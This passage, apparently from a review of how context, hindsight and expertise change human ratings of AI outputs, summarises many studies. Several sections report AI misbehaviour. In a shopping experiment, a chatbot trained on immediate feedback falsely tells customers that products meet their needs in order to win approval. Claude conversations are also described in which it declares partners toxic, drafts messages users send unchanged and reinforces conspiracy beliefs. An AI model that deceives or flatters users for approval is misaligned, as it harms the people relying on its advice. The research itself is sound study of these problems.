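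Two later studies suggest that who the user is could matter much more when the advice concerns health or money, though both used language models as judges. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had professionals write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A model judge scored the same answers with and without each profile. With the profile, the average safety score fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable users, but stayed the same or rose slightly for users with low vulnerability. Including up to five personal facts in the user's prompt, so that the answering model could adapt, did not close the gap.

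Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar result in real conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* uses 15,555 health conversations collected from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judge scored the answers twice, first without the user's history and then with a profile drawn from that person's earlier conversations. With the profile, the share of conversations in the high-risk band rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, from roughly one in five. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder.

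About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe became unsafe. They made up nearly 20% of all conversations, more than the net rise, so another few percent must have moved from unsafe to safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not compare these changes with how often the judge changes its score when it rates a conversation again with no new information. Neither study checked the context-aware scores against human raters or actual harm. The scores are evidence that the missing facts could matter, but they don't measure how much human labels would change.

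### Earlier turns of the conversation

Sometimes the information a rater needs is earlier in the conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a user asks for a travel laptop, adds a budget and a need for Linux support, rejects one model and then asks "Which is better?" A rater who sees only the last message can't tell which laptops the user means. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters saw the earlier turns but labelled only the final answer.

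*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) varied how much of a conversation raters saw. The 40 responses they rated came from a dataset of conversations in which one person played a film recommender and another played someone looking for a film. Crowd workers saw zero, three or seven earlier utterances, and seven covered the whole conversation so far. They judged relevance by whether a recommended film met the user's request. They rated usefulness on a three-level scale, and for this they could also see the user's reply.

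Raters who didn't see the earlier conversation were biased toward more positive labels on both measures. A suggested film looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the user has already seen it or wanted another genre.

The researchers also tried replacing the full conversation with the user's first request, a GPT-4 summary, or a GPT-4 statement of what the user wanted. The table gives agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa.

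| Context shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier utterances | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier utterances | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 statement of the user's goal | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as raters saw more of the conversation. Agreement on usefulness fell from 0.68 to 0.56 when they saw all of it, because the full history sometimes contradicted the user's reply. In some conversations, the recommender recommended a film the user had already mentioned or watched, and the user then said they would watch it. Raters who saw both had to decide which to base their rating on. With only 40 responses, part of that drop could be chance.

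Raters who saw the same amount of history agreed fairly well with each other, but on usefulness, the labels given with no history matched those given with the full history only 15% of the time. Random ratings on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time, so the extra context seems to have shifted the labels systematically. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't tell which set of labels was closer to the truth.

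The user's first request worked well as context in these conversations because people usually wanted the same kind of film throughout. For the laptop buyer, it would leave out the budget and the rejected laptop, which came up later. The GPT-4 summaries raised agreement on relevance a little, but raters complained that they left out the user's emotions. Those summaries date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might write better ones.

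In *InterMT* (2025), crowd workers rated individual turns of conversations with text and images, then the full conversation, before giving a preference label. Agreement rose by 5 to 10 percentage points under this procedure. The procedure also gave raters detailed criteria, so context alone may not explain the gain.

### Errors that only the whole document reveals

Context can also give raters more evidence for answering a question that is already clear. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested a claim that a machine matched professional translators at translating Chinese news into English. The claim was based on crowd workers' ratings of single sentences. Läubli and colleagues hired professional translators to compare the human and machine versions, both as isolated sentences and as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese and judged which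 version conveyed its meaning better (adequacy), while the other saw only the English and judged which version read better (fluency).

The table counts the judgments in favour of each version, leaving out ties.

| | Isolated sentences: human / machine | Whole documents: human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 86 / 103 | 104 / 74 |
| Fluency | 106 / 66 | 99 / 44 |

When judging adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole articles. For example, in an article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" every time, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A rater might accept "WeChat Move" in a single sentence, but a reader of the article would wonder whether these were three different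 apps. Raters who see the whole document can also notice when the translation uses the wrong meaning of a word, or when a connecting word doesn't fit the previous sentence.

At sentence level, raters slightly preferred the machine on adequacy. A document contains about eight sentences, so document ratings might make a small preference easier to detect, but pooling the same preferences would be more likely to enlarge the machine's lead than to reverse it.

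The raters still disagreed often, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The study also had no independent reference answer. Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better, so a shift towards them is an improvement only if that assumption is right. It was reasonable in 2018, when the system translated each sentence separately. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, translators read whole documents and gave two AI systems higher average scores than a professional human translation from English into Japanese. There is still a case for showing raters the whole document, but they may no longer prefer human translations to those of current systems.

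### Other outputs on the screen

A rater scoring one translation has little idea of what a better one would look like. Zouhar and colleagues tested whether seeing alternatives helps. Professional translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. The material included news, social media posts and video.

| Translations shown | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters | Gap when the same rater repeats |
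|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The gaps are average differences in points, so lower is better. Raters worked fastest and agreed most closely with each other when they saw three translations. Seeing three also gave the most stable ranking of systems when the researchers used only part of the data. Raters were most consistent with themselves when they saw four, although the margins of error on that measure overlap.

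Raters were faster partly because they marked fewer errors, averaging 1.5 per segment when they saw three translations and 1.9 when they saw one. Based on the recorded times, this accounts for more than half of the 24 seconds saved. Raters may have stopped marking trivial or imaginary errors after seeing the alternatives, or they may have missed real ones. The study has no independent list of errors, so we can't tell which.

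Showing raters several translations together also changed the scores. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw one version at a time and third when they saw three. A translation scored about half a point lower, on average, when a stronger one appeared beside it. This bias is small, and Zouhar and colleagues reduced its effect on the ranking by mixing the systems at random.

The layout and the task can matter as much as the information on the screen. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained raters a new screen for comparing five summaries. The raters could highlight words and had to rank their favourites instead of choosing one. Agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items as the raters got used to the new screen. Both screens showed five summaries, so the number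 of alternatives can't explain the drop.

### When raters have the full record

When researchers state the situation clearly and ask a narrow question, annotators can agree almost perfectly. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's stored preference should apply in each of 400 situations, and they agreed on 99.25%. They agreed less often on whether any of the replies was acceptable. In 26 situations, one rejected every reply while the other accepted at least one.

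Some context is unavailable to outside raters. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people talked with a chatbot and rated how similar its style was to their own. Their ratings had no significant association with those of third parties who judged the same dialogues. Which conversations the users liked was strongly related to their own similarity ratings, but only weakly related to the third parties' ratings.

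Raters need a lot of time to review the full context for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed complete records of an agent's work and checked the errors a model judge had flagged. This took about 20 minutes per record on one set of tasks and 30 on another. He and colleagues' annotators would have labelled about 25 pairs of chatbot answers in 20 minutes.

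Researchers can at least rule out unequal information as the cause of disagreement. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts exactly the information that a model judge had received. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped eight agent samples after human labelling, four because the scenario contained no clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible. A clearer request might have made the first four usable, but not the others.

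Raters can still make mistakes when they have full context. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read the complete history of failed agent tasks and looked for the step that caused each failure. They knew the task and its outcome, and had practised on 100 examples. Two annotators' answers matched in only 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

If each failure has one root cause, at least one annotator was wrong in every pair that disagreed, so at least 30% of these labels were wrong. Many annotators couldn't find the answer even though they were all answering the same question from the same record. Ambiguous cases probably explain only some of the disagreement, because the final review excluded just 60 of 1,200 records for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support.

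## Showing raters what happened afterwards

A hindsight rating is one that a rater gives after learning what followed from the AI output. For example, a rater might judge diet advice after learning whether the diet worked. Unlike the user's medical history, which a researcher could show raters from the start, this information only becomes available after the user has tried the diet.

Raters usually judge advice without seeing the results of following it, so their ratings are partly predictions. For example, a rater who calls a shopping recommendation helpful expects the purchase to turn out well, but most of what they know about the product may come from the recommendation.

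Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot admits this and gets 3 out of 5. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest set is 8K and gets a 5, but the customer would lower that to a 1 after switching the television on. The lie is rated two points above the honest answer at first and two points below it later, so training on the later ratings would penalize the lie instead of rewarding it.

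In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call these two kinds of judgment foresight and hindsight. They argue for hindsight because a chatbot can change what a rater expects from the television but not its resolution.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated online shop. Each scenario offered three versions of a product, and the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of each. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which versions met it.

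The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024. One learned from preferences formed straight after the conversation, and the other learned from preferences formed once the outcome of the purchase was known. They then recruited 200 people online and assigned each person to one of the two chatbots and one of ten scenarios.

Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, then bought an item or left. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the item.

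The researchers also scored each decision for "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable item scored up to 1, with the full point for the cheapest one.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
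| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots about equally. After they learned it, their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by 1.09 points (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), while their ratings of the other chatbot didn't detectably change (p = 0.90). The chatbots differed significantly in hindsight rating, utility and regret (p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵ for each).

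Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 5 × 10⁻⁴) but not for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). Users who rated the latter highly were not detectably more likely to have bought the right thing.

The only customers who rated twice without learning anything new in between were those who chose to buy nothing. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to such a group, so the experiment lacks a proper measure of how much ratings vary when people simply rate again. Customers of the hindsight-trained chatbot partly substitute for that group. They went through the same procedure and their average rating stayed the same, which suggests that asking again doesn't by itself lower ratings.

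The fall would probably be a different size in other settings. Participants spent no money of their own, and the researchers told them what to want, so a single fact determined whether the purchase succeeded. Training had also made one chatbot more likely to say whatever wins immediate approval, including falsehoods customers can't detect. Hindsight would probably change fewer ratings of a chatbot that rarely misleads people.

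### Simulated customers in training

The training labels came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, not from the participants, who judged the finished chatbots. The model played the customer, compared the service at two shops and chose the better one. For the hindsight version, it also simulated what happened after the purchase, then chose. Each task used 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

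The experiment therefore supports the claims that people revise their ratings when they learn the outcome and that training on a language model's simulated hindsight can produce a chatbot that serves people better. It doesn't test training on hindsight ratings from people.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, a simulated customer that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

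The gap between ratings and usefulness was larger in the simulations. After training on immediate feedback with one common method, an older model, Llama-2-7B, received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. After training on hindsight feedback, its rating was 0.41 and its utility 0.18. Human participants gave a lower rating of 3.74 out of 5, equivalent to 0.37 on the same scale, although they used a different model.

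When the researchers had the small model simulate the outcomes itself, utility after hindsight training was 0.12, still far better than −0.71. This fits their argument that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful, as long as the chatbot's claims to the customer don't influence the simulator's errors.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Finding out whether a research idea works can take months. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to do this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Si and colleagues had earlier asked experts to score ideas for research on language models without knowing whether each was written by an expert or by a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

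For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea; 19 ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. They chose their preferred topics, but the organizers assigned the ideas at random. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after execution.

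| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas led on every measure before execution and trailed on every measure afterwards, but only their early lead was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the human ideas' later lead significant on everything except novelty, but it overstates the certainty because it treats several reviews of one project as independent evidence. The AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

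The early scores also predicted individual ideas' later scores poorly. The correlation was weak in most cases and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

The later reviewers saw a finished project and commented on its experiments, comparisons and results, so they weren't simply judging the same idea with hindsight. The first reviewers had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. The later scores came from a new round of reviewing, so the study didn't measure whether individual reviewers changed their minds.

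An executor can also weaken an idea. In six AI projects, the executors replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. An early reviewer had praised one of these plans for consulting native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized the resulting project for having no human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

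Executors spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ideas. The shorter time could have hurt the AI projects, but reviewers scored both groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Scores for human ideas fell little after the same process, so the switch from bare ideas to finished projects doesn't easily explain why scores for AI ideas fell so far.

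This kind of hindsight costs roughly $2,900 per idea at the study's rates of pay. That covers 103 hours of work, the completion bonus and about four reviews, but not computing costs.

### Ratings from real use

People act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with AI and reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

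In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude rated conversations with "disempowerment potential", which means the conversations could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. In one typical pattern, Claude declared a user's partner toxic. In another, it wrote personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

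The researchers used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then compared the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
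| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The low approval for actions fits the idea that people judge advice differently after living with its consequences. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". But this comparison is between different conversations, not between one person's ratings before and after acting.

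Part of the result also follows from the method. The classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and a user who has just blamed Claude for a break-up is unlikely to click thumbs up. Users who followed its advice and were satisfied would not count as cases of distortion. The result for value judgments may be based on very few cases, since Sharma and colleagues found no such cases in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations.

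Users who appeared to adopt false beliefs continued to approve of the advice. Some came to believe in conspiracies against them, and some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Selection works in the opposite direction here and may inflate the above-average approval rate, because the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The cases still show that a person can act on a falsehood, suffer for it and remain pleased with the advice.

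Anthropic cautions in its summary that people who leave feedback may not be typical users and that conversations at both extremes are probably overrepresented.

Training won't necessarily reward the kinds of answers that users give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were neither much more nor much less likely to be disempowering than answers chosen without the reward model, even though users seemed to prefer disempowering answers.

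*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by having the same people rate the same conversations twice. A browser extension prompted them for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations.

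Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downward. Participants said they had checked other sources or looked again at their options. This evidence is weak because participants rated six qualities, and six independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 24% of the time even if nothing had changed. A booking email also doesn't prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice.

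### Sound advice with a bad result

Hindsight can make a label worse because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding could have known.

Suppose advice A works for 80% of people and advice B for 60%. A rater sees one person's result for each, prefers whichever worked, and tosses a coin if both worked or both failed. Only A works in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of comparisons, and only B works in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The rater tosses a coin in the other 56%, and so picks A 32% + 28% = 60% of the time. A rater who could judge the reasoning well might pick A more often without seeing the results.

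With enough labels, this kind of luck is tolerable because A still wins more often than B. Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose insurance costs $300 a year and covers fires, which strike one house in 500 each year and cause $200,000 of damage. The average yearly loss from fire is $400 per house, so the advice to insure is sound even before counting the risk of ruin. Yet after a year, 499 of 500 owners would have been $300 richer without the policy.

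If every owner rates the advice by their own result, 99.8% will prefer the advice not to insure. A reward model trained on those labels would score this bad advice 6.2 points higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. Collecting more labels would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because each label records only which advice the owner preferred, not by how much.

A developer could avoid this by showing raters the range of possible results instead of one. Liang and colleagues define the value of advice in hindsight as an average over possible outcomes, and a simulator can generate many outcomes for the same advice. A rater shown the results for all 500 houses would see that only one burned down.

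In the shopping experiment, luck did not affect whether a television met the requirement, because its resolution was fixed before the chatbot responded. Luck matters more in research, where a sensible idea can fail. Averaging over 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas should reduce its effect, but a single project's score may depend as much on luck as on the idea.

### Consequences the rater never sees

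Participants in the shopping experiment who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no television met the requirement, the customer would not learn of the mistake. Hindsight ratings of this kind can reveal bad purchases but not missed good ones, so training on them could favour a chatbot that too readily tells customers nothing is suitable.

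In real use, people also rarely learn the outcomes of both answers in a comparison. Someone who follows one answer about whether to change jobs won't learn how the other would have worked out. A simulator can supply the missing outcome, but the label then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Other consequences arrive too late. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much these can matter. They assume that the benefit at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If a rater sees N steps beyond the advice, the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two outputs by at most

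γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, two outputs can differ by at most 20 points. A rater who sees only the first step could miss up to 18 of those points, one who waits a year up to 5.1, and one who waits three years up to 0.4.

The formula accounts only for delay. It assumes that raters notice everything that happens during the period they observe and can tell whether it was good for them. That assumption fails for the Claude users who adopted false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also point out that they probably undercount harm, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Waiting longer won't correct a rating if the user never discovers the error, though an expert might have spotted it in the original answer.

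## Asking experts instead of lay raters

An expert can improve a label by catching an error that other raters miss. A pharmacist may notice that a chatbot has recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a lay rater who liked the answer would probably change their label if told. Experts can also apply a different standard of quality. A poet may reject a verse for its stale imagery, and a lay reader may agree that the imagery is common but still like the verse.

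A study that replaces lay raters with experts usually measures both effects at once. It also can't show how one person's label would change with learning, because it compares different people. Even experts don't know outcomes in advance. In Si and colleagues' study, experts scored AI research ideas much lower after other researchers had carried them out.

### Translators and crowd workers

Translation is well suited to studying error detection because a careless or less skilled reader can miss plain errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They compared ten translations of each text. Three of the ten were human for English to German, and two were human for Chinese to English.

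Crowd workers scored each segment (roughly a sentence) from 0 to 6, with the whole document available, and so did professional translators. A separate group of professionals used an error-marking method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted up to five errors in each segment and gave each one a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Lower MQM scores are better, because a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A segment with one major mistranslation, one minor awkward phrase and one misplaced comma scores 6.1.

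The table shows five of the ten Chinese-to-English versions, with their ranks in brackets.

| Version | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

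The crowd ranked a machine translation first that the professionals ranked seventh, and the crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh. The first two columns use the same scale, so the difference comes mainly from the raters. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one, but averaging over 2,000 segments should remove most random error even with one rating per segment.

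Crowd workers agreed with professionals much more closely on English-to-German translations than on Chinese-to-English ones. The rank correlation between their scores, calculated from the published rankings, is about 0.94 for English to German and 0.34 for Chinese to English. Even in German, the crowd rated the ten versions as nearly equal. Its averages spanned only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

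The error marks suggest that the professionals preferred the human translations because these contained fewer serious errors, mostly mistranslations, rather than because of a more refined taste. Rankings based only on major errors were almost the same as those based on all errors. The Chinese-to-English versions differed little in minor errors, all scoring between 0.74 and 0.82 points, and a human translation had the worst of these scores. The marks are stronger evidence than an expert score alone because another bilingual reader can check a highlighted mistranslation.

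The competition's own ratings differed even more from the error-marking results, and for Chinese to English the two rankings were negatively correlated. But the crowd workers who gave those ratings lacked the Chinese source text as well as the professionals' skill, and compared each output with a human translation in English.

Experts were less consistent on individual segments than on whole systems. The professionals' 0–6 scores and error scores ranked the systems almost identically, but across segments the two sets of scores had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods put 75% of pairs in the same order. Preference labels are judgments of individual items, so one expert label per item is much noisier than the system rankings suggest.

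Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a similar difference between professional translators and bilingual language-technology researchers, who were far from ordinary crowd workers. Two translators and three researchers ranked three English versions of each Chinese news sentence. Everyone saw the neighbouring sentences, so the extra context that changed translators' judgments in Läubli and colleagues' study can't explain the difference between the groups.

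The professionals rated the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's system, by 1.05 points on a scale derived from the rankings. The researchers rated it ahead by 0.38 points, which was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130, but that is still low and comes from only two people. One of them was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so some of the difference may reflect native knowledge of English rather than training in translation.

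### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters can also miss errors in a language they read fluently. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes this more likely. They had language models summarize news, describe products and explain how to do everyday tasks, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others.

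One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of the outputs, a second marked errors of several types, and a third rated how assertive each output sounded. The researchers then annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves, to estimate the true error rates.

Crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers. The gap was larger for outputs that sounded assertive and smaller for those that sounded cautious. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

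A separate test suggests that a bad overall impression leads raters to see errors that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors in them, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

These mistakes matter for preference labels because factual errors already had little effect on the overall scores. A refusal to answer lowered an output's quality score far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although this could be partly because better answers sound more confident.

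The researchers' annotations are a weaker standard than the professional translators', because the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also weren't specialists in every subject that a news summary or how-to guide might cover. They may have found more errors than the crowd workers because they were more careful and knew the error categories better, in which case crowd workers with more time and better instructions could find some of those errors too. The study shows that crowd workers miss errors that a more careful reader can find, but it doesn't show that the reader has to be an expert.

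### Expert writers and general readers

Literary prose may contain no errors to find. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three AI models did the same from written instructions and examples. Expert and general readers then compared human and AI excerpts, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

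The study had 28 expert readers and 516 college-educated general readers. The researchers later repeated the comparison with a ChatGPT model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

They report their results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. If AI text wins a share w of the comparisons, human text wins the rest, and the reported ratio is

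OR = [w / (1 − w)] ÷ [(1 − w) / w] = [w / (1 − w)]²

so

w = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 means the AI text won 74% of the time, which matches the probability the researchers give. The next table converts all eight odds ratios this way.

| Share of comparisons won by AI text | Experts: style | Experts: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
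| AI with instructions and examples | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's works | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, general readers rated the AI text higher on quality, while experts rated the human text higher. A reward model trained on the general readers' labels would score the AI text 0.30 points above the human text on the Bradley–Terry scale, and one trained on the experts' labels would score it 1.02 points below. If the labels were pooled with nine general readers for every expert, the AI text would still win 54% of the time, so the pooled labels would mostly reflect the general readers' preference.

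The general readers hardly agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better. Their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Kappa would have been zero if each general reader had picked the AI text 57% of the time regardless of the pair. Their labels show a slight overall preference for AI prose but are weak evidence about any particular excerpt. The low agreement could mean that they weren't reading closely, or that they read closely but had different tastes.

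Fine-tuning raised the share of quality judgments favoring the AI text by 31 percentage points among experts and 13 among general readers. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the excerpts that an automatic detector scored as most likely to be AI-written, while general readers showed little such tendency. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%, and the experts' tendency largely disappeared.

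Measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, explained about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' dislike. An expert can point to a cliché just as a translator can point to a wrong word, but a reader who is shown the cliché may not mind it. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not show the general readers what the experts had noticed and ask them to choose again, so we don't know whether those readers had missed the clichés or liked the prose anyway.

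The experts also had a stake in the outcome because they had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. That might explain some of their hostility to AI text, but it makes their later preference for the fine-tuned model more convincing. Because their preference changed with the model, a developer can't measure the gap between experts and lay readers once and apply it to later models.

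### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

People judging emotional support can miss features of a reply, and they can also disagree about what makes a reply good. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 write about 9,000 replies to Reddit posts whose writers vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist.

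The researchers separated comforting the user from endorsing the user's view of what happened or who was to blame. If a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she hates them, saying that this must hurt comforts the user, while saying that the friend is clearly cruel endorses the user's view. Language models acting as judges rated both the friend and therapist replies as more comforting than the default ones. They rated the friend replies as endorsing the user's view more than the default replies did, and the therapist replies as endorsing it less.

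Two annotators from a counselling programme checked 60 replies, and 94 lay adults rated those 60 and 30 others. By majority vote, lay raters identified 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both trained annotators had marked. They identified 86% of the comforting behaviours. Lay raters scored the helpfulness of the default, friend and therapist replies at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, with no significant difference.

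The 60% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. The two trained annotators also had trouble agreeing on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort. The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating on endorsement about as well, with a kappa of 0.41. Averages contain less random error than single ratings, so the two endorsement kappas aren't strictly comparable, but they do make the lay raters look better at recognizing endorsement.

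The similar helpfulness scores don't show that lay raters overlooked something they would have disliked. The replies differed only modestly in how much they endorsed, with friend replies agreeing with the user's account of causes 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies did. Raters may also have noticed the endorsement and approved of it. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone really has treated the user unfairly.

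The trained annotators marked which behaviours were present but did not judge which reply was better, so the study does not compare lay preferences with expert preferences. The lay raters judged replies to strangers' problems, and someone in distress might value the same reply differently.

### Disagreement among experts

If experts know the right answers to hard cases, they should agree on them more often than other careful people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this on political texts, not AI outputs. The researchers had 13 language models give yes-or-no labels to texts from earlier studies, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. From each of two studies, they chose the ten texts the models agreed on most and the ten the models agreed on least.

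Five political scientists with relevant expertise then labelled the texts, two for one study and three for the other. The three researchers, doctoral students in government and public policy, also labelled them, as did crowd workers. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same label.

| | Texts where models agreed | Texts where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
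| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 60% is little better than chance. If every text had one right answer and experts made independent mistakes, these figures would mean that each expert was wrong on about 3% of the easy texts and 28% of the hard ones. Alternatively, the hard texts may allow more than one reading.

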